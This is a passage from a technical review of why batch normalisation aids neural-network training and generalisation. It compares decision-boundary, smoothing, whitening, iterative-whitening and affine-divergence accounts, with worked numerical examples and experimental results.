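This is smallest when c = μ, so subtracting the mean puts the boundary in the best position for a given w. The boundary's direction depends only on w. In deeper layers, the nonlinearities of earlier layers fold each boundary when we view it in the input space. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that moving a boundary closer to an example's activations in a layer also moves the folded boundary closer to the example in the input space.

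This was tested in a randomly initialised nine-layer ResNet by counting the boundaries that pass close to 100 CIFAR images and close to 100 images of random noise with the same mean and variance. With BN, the boundaries concentrated around the CIFAR images but not around the noise. With zero or random constant terms instead of BN, they did not concentrate around the CIFAR images.

With more boundaries near the data, the network can vary its output more finely there. To see whether this helps training, Balestriero and Baraniuk used BN only to initialise a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They computed BN's means and standard deviations once over the training set, then froze them. The network learned faster and reached higher accuracy than one with ordinary random initialisation. They attribute the gain to the position of the boundaries, but this initialisation also rescales every layer's activations,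 which can improve training by itself. Testing a network with rescaled activations but unmoved boundaries would help to separate the two effects.

Balestriero and Baraniuk also found that fixing β at 0 barely affected performance. A network with one hidden layer needs β because all its boundaries would otherwise pass through the data mean. But in a deeper network, later layers can place their boundaries elsewhere, so a restriction on what one layer can represent may matter little for what the network learns.

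During training, the boundaries also shift slightly from one mini-batch to the next. Balestriero and Baraniuk argue that this widens the gap between the network's decision boundary and the training examples. When they added noise that raised the variance of the batch statistics by about 15%, the accuracy of a nine-layer ResNet rose from 93.34% to 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.22% to 72.74% on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. The gains are small, and accuracy alone does not show that the gap widened.

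### The complexity of random networks

If most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions, training may be more likely to find a simple one. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Neural Redshift* by drawing random weights for small networks with two inputs and evaluating each network on a grid of points. They measured each function's complexity by its frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well its values compress.

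Random ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine nonlinearities, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Normalisation almost eliminated the effect of weight size for all the nonlinearities, and Teney and colleagues list normalisation among the components that lower complexity.

They tested only layer normalisation, not BN, and placed it before each nonlinearity in the small networks. They also varied the scale of the layer normalisation in an untrained GPT-2 model, and larger scales led to more complex generated text sequences.

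Part of the result should carry over to BN, because BN also cancels the size of the weights and leaves γ to set the size of the pre-activations. But the claim that normalisation lowers complexity may not carry over. Fei and colleagues found that BN pushes nearly identical examples further apart with each layer of a very wide random ReLU network, so small changes in the input have larger effects. Random networks with BN may therefore become more complex with depth even when they use ReLU.

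Low complexity at initialisation seems to affect training, although a network can still represent complex functions with precisely chosen weights. Teney and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a classification task that involves addition modulo a number, where a smaller number makes the labels alternate more rapidly. ReLU networks fitted the training data in all three but generalised only in the simplest. Some networks with other nonlinearities solved all three when the researchers multiplied the pre-activations by a suitable constant. With BN, γ could serve as that constant, but gradient descent would have to find a suitable value.

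### Learning fine detail

BN also helps some networks learn rapidly varying functions. A coordinate network represents a single image by mapping each pixel's position to its colour. Ordinary ReLU networks learn the smooth parts of the image first and the fine detail very slowly.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks* using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs for different examples. If this matrix stays roughly constant during training, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t is training time. Fine detail tends to correspond to small eigenvalues, so the network tends to learn it slowly.

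In wide networks, the kernel's entries for pairs of different examples are nearly equal, which creates one very large eigenvalue for functions that are constant over the data. Subtracting the mean removes this eigenvalue, much as centring the inputs removes the largest eigenvalue in least squares. Cai, Zhu and colleagues calculated that BN in the last layer greatly reduces the spread of the eigenvalues but leaves their average at the same order of magnitude. When they fitted a one-dimensional signal, the most common eigenvalues rose from about 0.001 to about 1 with BN and to about 0.1 with layer normalisation, while the largest fell from about a million to 100,000.

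This result is mainly about training speed, but speed can determine which function a network learns if training stops before the fine detail appears. The normalised networks recovered more texture when reconstructing an image. In their image-compression experiments, Cai, Zhu and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times as high with normalisation as without it, so the larger steps may account for some of the improvement there.

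Layer normalisation made random functions simpler in Teney and colleagues' experiments, but it helped coordinate networks learn finer detail. These findings are compatible because the complexity of a random function is a separate property from how fast a network learns different frequencies. Neither finding alone shows whether normalisation makes the function a network has after training simpler.

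### Does batch normalisation control capacity?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Than argues that normalisation lowers this constant exponentially in the number of layers, and calls this "capacity control". A weight matrix W stretches distances by at most a factor of its largest singular value, ‖W‖, and ReLU does not stretch them. Without BN, the network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of ‖W‖ over all its layers.

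At inference, BN without γ and β divides each feature by a fixed standard deviation. If every standard deviation is at least σ, each BN layer multiplies the bound by at most 1/σ. With σ = 10, 20 BN layers multiply it by at most 10⁻²⁰.

Than's own bound is weaker because it uses the Euclidean length of the vector of all the 1/σ values in a layer, while the exact factor is the largest of those values. For 512 features with σ = 10, the Euclidean length is about 2.3 and the exact factor is 0.1. For a layer of this width, Than's bound shows a reduction only if the standard deviations exceed about 23.

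Than measured these quantities in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The product of the weight norms was around 10⁵⁰, and the reduction factor from 20 BN layers was about 10⁻²⁵. Their product gives a Lipschitz bound of about 10²⁵, which is far too large to indicate how the trained network behaves. Than's bound on the difference between training and test loss is also uninformative here, because it contains a term proportional to the Lipschitz bound.

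Adding BN to a network while keeping its weights produces a different function, which may well have a smaller Lipschitz constant. But γ and β can undo the standardisation and restore the original function, so the reduction does not imply that BN makes the function class smaller. Than leaves out γ and β and acknowledges this as a limitation.

Even with γ fixed at 1, a large standard deviation need not mean a smoother function, because it may only reflect longer weights, whose length BN cancels. Gradient steps lengthen the weights under BN, so some of the growth in variance that Than measured during training may have had no effect on the function. For one unit, the Lipschitz constant after BN is

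‖w‖/√(wᵀΣw)

which is one over the standard deviation of the data along w. In the example with two correlated features, it is 0.73 for w = (1, 1) and 3.16 for w = (1, −1).

When the variances are small, BN therefore increases the Lipschitz constant. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes ten times as steep, and ten such layers could raise the bound by a factor of 10¹⁰. Setting ε to 0.00001 limits the increase to a factor of about 316 per layer. Than notes that BN's derivative is large when the variance is small, and found small variances at the start of training in both networks tested. Yang and colleagues calculated that gradients grow exponentially in random networks with BN, which also shows that BN can make a network more sensitive to its inputs.

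BN could still limit capacity in practice if training kept the scales γ small. Weight decay on γ and the mini-batch noise that Luo and colleagues analysed both push γ towards smaller values, but neither sets an upper limit on it.

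## Does whitening explain why batch normalisation speeds up training?

Whitening explains at most part of the speed-up. Centring and rescaling the features helps, as the whitening argument predicts, but the largest benefit of batch normalisation seems to be that it lets deep networks train with much larger learning rates. Partially removing the remaining correlations between features can speed up training further, but removing them fully usually doesn't, and the extra computation can cancel the gain.

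Ioffe and Szegedy used BN and higher learning rates to match the accuracy of an existing ImageNet network in 7% of the training steps. If BN speeds up training by partly whitening each layer's inputs, disturbing the means and variances it fixes should remove the speed-up, and adding the missing decorrelation should increase it. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Adding noise after batch normalisation

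Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, trained three versions of a VGG network on CIFAR-10: one without BN, one with BN, and one with random noise added after each BN layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than 1, and its distribution differed between units and changed at every training step. The layer inputs in the noisy network therefore had even less stable means and variances than those in the network without BN.

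The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary BN, and both did much better than the network without BN. The same amount of noise prevented the network without BN from training at all.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured internal covariate shift through its effect on learning. They compared a layer's gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers. If BN reduced the shift, it should make the two gradients more alike, but they differed about as much as they did without BN, or more. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradient hardly changed without BN. With BN, the two gradients were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained much better.

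These results are strong evidence against Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation that BN helps by keeping input distributions stable. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that BN helps by improving conditioning, because moderate noise can leave the variances of different features fairly similar. If noise raised the standard deviation of some features by a quarter and left the others unchanged, the condition number of an uncorrelated layer would rise only from 1 to about 1.56. The next BN layer also subtracts any constant that the noise adds to its pre-activations.

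In another experiment, Santurkar and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in BN with other measures of a feature's size, such as its average or largest absolute value. These versions trained about as well as BN, although their input distributions shifted more than those of networks without normalisation. Exact unit variance is therefore unnecessary. However, each version still brings the features to similar scales, so rescaling may still help.

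### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that BN helps by making the loss surface smoother, so that the gradient changes less as the weights move. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer distance, which allows larger steps. To test this, they moved along the gradient direction at various points in training and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed almost 100 times as much without BN as with it.

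They also proved a result about inserting one BN layer into a network. For one unit, let g be the vector of gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs on the m examples of a mini-batch. Let x̂ be the standardised outputs, and σ their standard deviation before BN. With BN, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the original outputs is at most

(γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − (g₁ + … + gₘ)²/m − (g₁x̂₁ + … + gₘx̂ₘ)²/m)

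The two subtracted terms arise because BN cancels any shift or rescaling of a unit's outputs, so the gradient has no component in those directions. In the earlier example, the outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 became −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 3, then ‖g‖² is 12, and the two terms remove 9 and 1.8. With γ = σ, the squared gradient norm falls from 12 to 1.2.

The factor γ²/σ² can also enlarge the gradient. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the factor equals 100. Santurkar and colleagues note that σ tends to be large in practice, which would make the factor small.

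Yang and colleagues point out that the theorem behind this account covers only a single BN layer added at a single moment in training, so little can be concluded from it about a deep network with BN throughout. Kohler and colleagues object that a smoother loss can at best improve the constant in a convergence rate, not the rate itself.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports measurements that raise a further objection. In a network trained on the full data set at each step, the curvature along the update direction started near zero, then jumped to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there. This value is the largest curvature at which gradient descent is stable on a quadratic loss. The same thing happened with and without BN, so the learning rate determined the final curvature. The result covers full-batch training of one architecture,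 whereas Santurkar and colleagues trained their VGG network on mini-batches.

Other work supports the smoothing account. In *PyHessian* (2019), removing BN from a 38-layer ResNet made the loss surface sharper along the two directions of greatest curvature, though removing the skip connections did too. *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization* (Wei, Stokes and Schwab, 2019) calculates that BN lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, another measure of curvature. It also derives the largest learning rate at which training should converge, and its experiments agreed with this prediction.

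Smoothing and whitening may be compatible explanations. In least squares, the largest curvature limits the learning rate, but the number of steps needed depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Most of the evidence about smoothing concerns only the largest curvature, so it does not show whether BN also reduces the ratio, as whitening does.

### Larger learning rates

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of BN from that of the learning rate. With BN, a 110-layer ResNet learned CIFAR-10 in 165 passes through the data at an initial learning rate of 0.1. Without BN, it needed a rate of 0.0001 and about 2,400 passes, and its final accuracy was lower. They then trained the network with BN at 0.0001 for the same number of passes, and it did no better than the network without BN. With BN at a rate of 0.003, the results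 were between those at 0.0001 and 0.1.

This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the larger learning rates that BN allows. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because with BN the effective step size also depends on the length of the weight vectors, so the same nominal learning rate can change the two networks' functions by different amounts.

Without BN, training failed at high learning rates because, after a large gradient step, activations grew from layer to layer until the loss exploded. BN prevents this by resetting the mean and variance of each channel at every layer. When Bjorck and colleagues updated these statistics only every other batch, the network could no longer train at high learning rates.

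The untrained network without BN also predicted nearly the same class for every image. The gradients from almost every image therefore pointed in the same direction, so they added up instead of partly cancelling. In a middle layer, they were almost 100 times as large as with BN. Much of the early training went into correcting a bias unrelated to the content of the images, and this correction limited the learning rate for everything else.

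With a single BN layer at the end, the network could train at a learning rate of 0.03 and reached 90.1% accuracy. Bjorck and colleagues estimate that this layer provides two-thirds of BN's total improvement. It cannot whiten the inputs of the layers before it, so much of the benefit does not require whitening throughout the network.

However, the result fits the centring part of the whitening argument. The shared bias towards one class seems to limit the step size much as uncentred features do in least squares, and subtracting the mean at the last layer reduces this bias.

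The explanation based on gradients is disputed. Bjorck and colleagues hold that BN improves the gradients, but Yang and colleagues write that their analysis of residual networks with BN led to the opposite conclusion.

BN also makes the choice of learning rate less important, because steps that are too large lengthen the weights, which shrinks the effective steps until they are small enough. Cai and colleagues' one-neuron analysis shows this effect.

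*Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) turned this into a guarantee for deep networks. Even with a fixed learning rate, such as 0.3, for all the weights followed by BN, the size of the gradient shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/2) over T steps of full-batch gradient descent. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the rate is T^(−1/4).

These rates for full-batch training only match the best known bound for a well-tuned learning rate, so the theorem explains why BN needs less tuning but not why it would beat a well-tuned network without BN. The argument also doesn't involve whitening, since weight normalisation has the same invariance to the scale of the weights.

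### Rescaling the gradient instead of the features

BN standardises features, makes the output independent of the weights' scale, and adds noise from the mini-batch. Lafond, Vasilache and Bottou (2017), in *Diagonal Rescaling For Neural Networks*, studied the effect of standardisation separately by changing only the gradient steps and leaving the network's outputs as they were. They call their method a whitening reparametrisation, but it only centres and rescales each feature, so in this report's terms it is standardisation.

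In ordinary training, the gradient for the weight from input i to unit j is gⱼxᵢ, where gⱼ is the gradient with respect to the unit's output. Lafond and colleagues used a step proportional to

gⱼ(xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ²

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the input. This is the same step that gradient descent would take on standardised inputs, translated back to the original weights. If a feature's standard deviation is 10, the method divides the steps of its weights by 100. They estimated μᵢ and σᵢ with running averages over recent mini-batches, and scaled each layer's steps according to its number of inputs and how often it reuses each weight.

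On CIFAR-10, BN lowered the training loss of a small convolutional network only slightly faster than SGD without normalisation, while the reparametrisation quickly drove the loss to zero. The network trained with the reparametrisation overfitted, but adding a penalty on large weights brought its test error down to the same level as BN's, at a similar rate.

The experiment is good evidence that standardising features speeds up optimisation by itself, because the method doesn't change the function being computed or the noise in the forward pass. It also suggests that BN's mini-batch noise may make the training loss fall more slowly while limiting overfitting.

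On ImageNet, the method worked with 100,000 training images but failed with the full million, where it did not reach the best training loss of plain SGD. Lafond and colleagues found that the running averages were occasionally far from the true statistics, which caused very large weight changes. Some ReLU units then output zero for every image and could not recover, because their gradients were also zero.

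The statistics could change quickly because the activations in a ReLU network can change scale without affecting its output. For example, doubling the weights into a unit doubles its activations, and halving the weights out of it keeps the network's output the same. Small numerical errors combined with large steps can move the weights in this way. BN avoids the problem by computing new statistics for every mini-batch, which is consistent with Bjorck and colleagues' finding that outdated statistics prevent high learning rates.

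The rapid changes occur mostly early in training. Lafond and colleagues used BN for the first pass through ImageNet and then switched to their own method, which trained about as well per pass as BN and took less time for each pass. So better conditioning seems to provide much of the speed after the early phase, while BN's up-to-date statistics keep the early phase stable.

### Whitening within each batch

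Researchers tested the second prediction by building layers that add the decorrelation BN leaves out. In 2015, Desjardins and colleagues whitened activations with a matrix they updated only periodically, which could make training unstable. In *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (DBN, 2018), Huang and colleagues instead computed the whitening matrix from each mini-batch and backpropagated through that computation.

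PCA whitening failed in this layer because axes with similar variances swapped places, which Huang and colleagues call stochastic axis swapping. If two axes have variances of 1.02 and 0.98 in one batch, and 0.97 and 1.01 in the next, an example that was (2, 0) becomes roughly (0, 2). This can happen even when every step uses the full data set, because each weight update changes the variances.

ZCA whitening avoids the problem because its final rotation undoes any reordering of the axes. A small change in the covariance then changes the whitened features only slightly, as long as no variance is close to zero.

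ZCA whitening is still numerically unstable when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, because the derivative of the eigenvalue decomposition contains the terms 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ), which then become very large. In later experiments by Huang and colleagues, this instability prevented several networks from training.

Training was also slower with full whitening than with partial whitening. Huang and colleagues split the features into groups and whitened only within each group. Groups of one feature give standardisation, and a single group of all the features gives full whitening. A six-layer network with 128 units per layer, trained on photographs of faces in batches of 256, trained faster with groups of 16 features than with either standardisation or full whitening.

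A VGG network on CIFAR-10 needed fewer passes through the data with DBN, using groups of 16, than with BN. This was true for two optimisers, two nonlinearities and both positions of the normalisation layer, and test error fell by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. DBN also trained better than BN in deep networks without skip connections, and at four times the usual learning rate.

However, each pass took 467 seconds using DBN with groups of 16, compared with 164 seconds with BN and 1,004 seconds with full whitening. With groups of 16, DBN would save time only if it reached the same loss in less than about 35% as many passes as BN. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DBN, because its code was not optimised and used only 20% to 40% of the processor's capacity, compared with over 95% for BN.

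### Whitening by Newton's iteration

In *Iterative Normalization* (IterNorm, 2019), Huang and colleagues replaced the eigenvalue decomposition with a few matrix multiplications, which graphics processors perform efficiently. They first divide the covariance matrix Σ by its trace, the sum of the variances, to get a matrix S whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. Starting from P₀ = I, they then repeat

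Pₖ = ½(3Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁³S)

As k grows, Pₖ approaches S^(−1/2), and dividing it by the square root of the trace gives an approximation to the ZCA whitening matrix.

The iteration whitens directions with large variance first. The table shows its effect on the earlier example of two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9.

| Iterations | Variance along (1, 1) | Variance along (1, −1) | Condition number |
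|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

Each iteration can multiply a variance by at most 2.25, so stopping early leaves directions with little variance almost unwhitened. After five iterations, a direction that started with one ten-thousandth of the total variance has a variance of only about 0.006, whereas exact whitening would raise it to 1.

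This turned out to be an advantage. When Huang and colleagues varied the number of iterations in a VGG network from 0 to 7, training was slowest at 0 and 7, and 7 also gave much worse test accuracy. They settled on 5 iterations.

The next table shows how much each method reduced the network's test error on CIFAR-10 relative to BN, in percentage points. DBN used groups of 16.

| Training setting | DBN | IterNorm |
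|---|---|---|
| Batch size 256 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Batch size 1,024 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Batch size 16 | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| Batch size 256, learning rate ten times as high | 0.17 | 0.75 |

IterNorm also needed the fewest passes through the data in all four settings. With batches of 16, DBN lost nearly all its advantage over BN, while IterNorm kept its advantage.

IterNorm takes about 2hwmd² + Td³ multiplications for T iterations, d channels and m images with h × w positions each. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with d input and d output channels takes 9hwmd². For 32 images, 14 × 14 positions, 256 channels and five iterations, IterNorm takes about a quarter as many multiplications as the layer. At inference, IterNorm can be folded into a neighbouring layer, as BN can.

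### Why full whitening can be slower

In *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening* (2020), Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 256 units per layer on handwritten digits, using batches of 1,024. The network trained more slowly with full ZCA whitening than with BN, even though full whitening gives each batch a perfect condition number. It trained faster than with BN when the units were whitened in groups of 16.

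They attribute this to noise, since an example's output varies more from batch to batch with ZCA whitening than with BN. Larger batches and smaller groups reduced this noise for ZCA whitening but barely affected it for PCA whitening.

A standard result on random matrices shows how large this noise can be. Suppose 256 features are truly uncorrelated with variance 1. In a batch of 1,024 independent examples, the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Whitening the batch stretches some directions by a factor of 2 and shrinks others by a third, and these directions change with every batch. For a group of 16 features, the eigenvalues range from about 0.77 to 1.27, so the distortion is at most about 14%.

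Sampling noise cannot be the whole explanation, because in the 2019 experiments full whitening trained a small network more slowly than IterNorm even when every step used all 60,000 training images, which eliminates such noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that full whitening amplifies low-variance directions that carry little useful information. The least-squares argument does not include this drawback because it is only about the number of steps needed to fit the targets in every direction, whether or not fitting them helps the network.

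Together, these experiments support a limited version of the whitening account. Some decorrelation beyond BN speeds up training per pass, as the account predicts. But full whitening is not the fastest, as it would be if the condition number alone determined training speed.

### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments measured accuracy after a fixed number of passes, so their results don't separate training speed from generalisation. The table shows the error of a ResNet-50 when whitening layers replace some of its BN layers, or when an extra whitening layer comes before the output layer.

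| Method | Where it whitens | Error with BN | Error with whitening | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBN (2018) | First normalisation layer | 24.87% | 24.29% | 120% on several processors, 16% on one |
| IterNorm (2019) | First normalisation layer | 23.95% | 23.28% | not given |
| IterNorm (2019) | Also before the output layer | 23.95% | 22.91% | negligible |
| Improved IterNorm (2020) | First layer and before the output layer | 23.80% | 22.82% | 7% |
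| Improved IterNorm (2020) | Also every third BN layer | 23.80% | 22.72% | 30% |

The 2020 version averages the covariance matrices over training and computes the whitening matrix from that average once training ends. This gives more stable results than averaging the whitening matrices.

Whitening more layers did not bring proportionally larger gains. In an 18-layer ResNet, replacing the first BN layer with IterNorm reduced the error from 29.76% to 29.34%, and replacing all of them reduced it only to 29.30%. In the 2020 experiments, Cholesky whitening, which is exact but noisier than ZCA, raised accuracy from 70.31% to 70.89% when used at the start and end of the network, but lowered it to 68.56% when it also replaced every second BN layer.

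If BN worked mainly by whitening every layer's inputs, we would expect fuller whitening to help most when applied throughout the network. Huang and colleagues offer another possible reason why it didn't. The branches of a ResNet tend to learn small corrections to the signal that the skip connections carry, and whitening may enlarge those corrections too much.

Two papers propose ways to make batch whitening more practical. Zhang, Nezhadarya and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Whitening Batch Normalization*, update the whitening matrix gradually instead of recomputing it at each step. They report that their method converges faster than BN and adds less computation than IterNorm. *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization* (2021) notes that IterNorm's balance between noise and degree of whitening is hard to tune, and changes the surrounding convolutional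 layers to make training more stable.

### The affine divergence

A more recent account does not start from whitening or from the shape of the loss. Bird (2025), in *The Affine Divergence*, observes that gradient descent takes the steepest step for a network's weights but not for its activations. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The steepest step for z would be −ηg. But z changes only through W and b:

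1. Gradient descent changes W by −ηgxᵀ and b by −ηg.
2. For the same input x, the output therefore changes by −ηgxᵀx − ηg.
3. This equals −ηg(‖x‖² + 1).

The extra factor, 1 + ‖x‖², varies between examples. If ‖x‖² is 3 for one example and 99 for another, the factors are 4 and 100, so the second example's output moves 25 times as far for the same gradient. A few examples with large activations can therefore dominate a batch's update.

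Dividing x by its length makes the factor equal to 2 for every example, which a smaller learning rate can offset. This division is nearly the same as RMSNorm without a learned scale, so Bird derives a form of normalisation without assuming that activations need a particular mean or variance.

BN corrects the mismatch only partly, because it standardises each feature over the batch and does not fix the length of each example. Correlations between features make these lengths vary more. For 512 standardised Gaussian features with a root-mean-square correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of ‖x‖² is about 43% of its mean, compared with 6% without correlations. On this account, decorrelation might therefore also help by making the lengths more equal, although normalising each example's length would correct the mismatch more directly.

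Bird also derives a second solution, (Wx + b)/√(‖x‖² + 1), which makes the factor exactly 1. Unlike BN, this layer is not invariant to the scale of its weights, since doubling W and b doubles its output. Bird reports that it outperformed conventional normalisation layers in several tests, which suggests that scale invariance is not essential for good training. The theory predicts that the new layers should do worse as batches get larger, and they did in Bird's experiments.

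The derivation considers one layer and one example at a time, and keeps only effects proportional to the learning rate. In a batch, the other examples also change the shared weights, so a gradient step on the summed loss changes the output for example i by −η times the sum of gⱼ(xⱼᵀxᵢ + 1) over all examples j. Normalising each example's length does not remove the terms with j ≠ i. These terms depend on the constant 1 and on the off-diagonal entries of the sample Gram matrix K, which BN makes smaller in deep random networks.

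## Does whitening help or harm generalisation?

Whitening can raise or lower a model's accuracy on new data. It does most harm when there are few training examples relative to the number of features, and it can help when labels are noisy or depend on directions in which the inputs barely vary. Batch normalisation (BN) discards much less information about the inputs than whitening, and it often raises test accuracy slightly. But networks with BN are easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs, and they memorise wrong labels more readily.

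### What a fully connected network uses from its inputs

*Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable*, by Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, makes the main theoretical case against whitening. Its theorem covers any network with a fully connected first layer whose initial weights have an isotropic distribution, meaning that no direction is more likely than another. Independent Gaussian weights with equal variances are one example. The later layers and the loss function can take any form.

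Let the columns of X be n training examples with d features each, let W be the first layer's weights, and let Z = WX be its pre-activations. The argument has four steps:

1. Before training, rotating all the examples together doesn't change the distribution of Z, because the random weights favour no direction. The distribution therefore depends only on the inner products between examples, which are the entries of the sample Gram matrix K = XᵀX.
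2. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. A gradient step changes W by −ηGXᵀ, so it changes Z by −ηGXᵀX = −ηGK.
3. The later layers receive only Z, so the inputs influence their training only through K.
4. For new inputs X′, the same step changes the pre-activations by −ηGXᵀX′. This again involves only inner products.

The network's predictions therefore depend on the inputs only through the inner products among the training and test examples. This restriction is mild by itself, because the inner products determine every distance and angle between examples. For instance, a fully connected network learns equally well if we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way.

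### Whitening with few examples

Whitening makes the restriction severe. Wadia and colleagues define whitening as a linear transformation that turns every nonzero eigenvalue of XXᵀ into 1, without centring the data. XXᵀ and K have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If n is at most d and the examples are linearly independent, all n eigenvalues of K are nonzero, so whitening turns K into the identity. The whitened examples are then orthogonal and have length 1, regardless of their original lengths and angles.

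How much whitening harms generalisation depends on which examples we use to compute the whitening matrix. Full whitening uses the training and test inputs together. If the total number of examples is no greater than the number of features, every test input becomes orthogonal to every training input. The network's predictions then contain no information about the correct test labels, so its test accuracy is no better than chance.

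Practitioners usually compute the whitening matrix from the training inputs alone. The training examples still become orthogonal to each other, but a test input can have nonzero inner products with them. During training, the test input's first-layer pre-activations change by the sum of the changes for the training examples, each weighted by its inner product with the test input. The network can therefore interpolate between training examples, but its later layers learn nothing about how those examples relate to each other.

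For example, suppose the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the test input is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which is similar to the first. Full whitening makes all three orthogonal, which removes this similarity. Whitening based on only the training inputs leaves those two unchanged, since they are already orthogonal and have length 1. The test input keeps its inner products of 0.9 and 0.1 with them, so its pre-activations mostly follow those of the first training input.

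In a linear model that starts from zero weights, whitening based on the training inputs changes the predictions during training but not the final ones. After gradient flow has run for time t, the weight along an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue λ has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of its final value. With eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, the fractions at t = 0.5 are 99% and 5%. If the first direction contains the signal and the second mostly noise, stopping then captures the signal and avoids most of the noise. On whitened data, the weights along both directions approach their final values at the same rate, so early stopping cannot separate the signal from the noise.

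### Whitening with more examples than features

When the number of examples n exceeds the number of features d, whitening removes only part of the information in K. Wadia and colleagues show that nd − d(d − 1)/2 numbers are enough to determine K without whitening, and at most (n − d)d with it. The difference between these two expressions is d(d + 1)/2, the number of distinct entries in the feature covariance matrix.

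A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so whitening removes about 4.7 million numbers. That is 34% of the total for 6,000 images but only 3% for 50,000. The count doesn't measure how useful the lost information is, and a network might generalise better without information that misleads it. Only experiments can therefore settle whether whitening harms generalisation in this case.

### Experiments with whitened images

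Wadia and colleagues drew data sets of many sizes from standard image collections. They trained each model on unwhitened images, on images whitened using the training set, and, for the simpler models, on fully whitened images.

- **Linear models:** The inputs were 512 features that an untrained convolutional network computed from CIFAR-10 images. With full whitening and fewer examples than features, the models performed at chance level. Whitening based on the training set did better than that, but worse than no whitening. Estimating the whitening matrix from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images helped only slightly.
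- **Fully connected networks:** On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks trained on fully whitened data guessed at random until the data set had more than 276 images. That is roughly the number of directions in which the digits vary, although each image has 784 pixels. On CIFAR-10, a 20% gap in performance between whitened and unwhitened data remained at the largest size, where there were more than ten times as many images as features.
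- **Wide residual networks:** These start with a convolutional layer, so the theorem does not apply to them. Whitening based on the training set still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, even when there were more images than features. But accuracy began to recover at smaller data sets than the theory would suggest, perhaps because convolutional layers build in some knowledge of how images are structured.

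Whitening also made training much faster. On large data sets, fully connected networks with whitening reached the same training accuracy in about a hundredth as many passes through the data as without it. These networks used the same learning rate with and without whitening, so tuning it separately for each case might change both the speedup and the loss in accuracy.

A second-order method, which preconditions the gradient to correct for curvature, had similar effects. In a small convolutional network, unregularised Gauss–Newton reached its best validation loss in about a hundredth of the steps that gradient descent needed, but its test loss was higher.

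Regularising the method removed this disadvantage. Wadia and colleagues replaced the curvature matrix B with (1 − λ)B + λI before inverting it, where λ = 0 gives pure Gauss–Newton and λ = 1 gives gradient descent. With 10,240 training images and λ near 0.5, the regularised method reached a lower test loss than gradient descent and still trained in fewer steps. At this setting, it equalises progress along high-curvature directions but still learns slowly along low-curvature ones. This resembles the finding that whitening layers work best when they leave low-variance directions partly unwhitened.

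### When preconditioning helps

Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, worked out when preconditioning the gradient improves generalisation in least squares with more features than examples. In this setting, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Ordinary gradient descent from zero finds the shortest of these. If we precondition the gradient with Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, it instead finds the one whose output varies least over the data distribution. Whitening the inputs with Σ^(−1/2) has the same effect.

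Preconditioning gradient descent with a covariance matrix Σ computed from the training set alone leads to the same final weights as ordinary gradient descent, just as whitening a linear model's training inputs does. To get a different solution, we need Σ to be the covariance of the whole population, estimated from additional data, which can be unlabelled.

To compare the two solutions, suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1, and the only training example is (2, 1). The table gives the weights each method learns and the average squared error of its predictions on new inputs.

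| What determines the label | Label | Weights without preconditioning | Weights with preconditioning | Error without | Error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first feature | 2 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.5, 1) | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| The second feature | 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.5) | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Noise alone | 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Preconditioning does worse than ordinary gradient descent when the label depends on the high-variance feature, and better when it depends on the low-variance feature or on noise. If the two features are equally likely to determine the label, gradient descent has the lower average error, 0.80 compared with 1.25.

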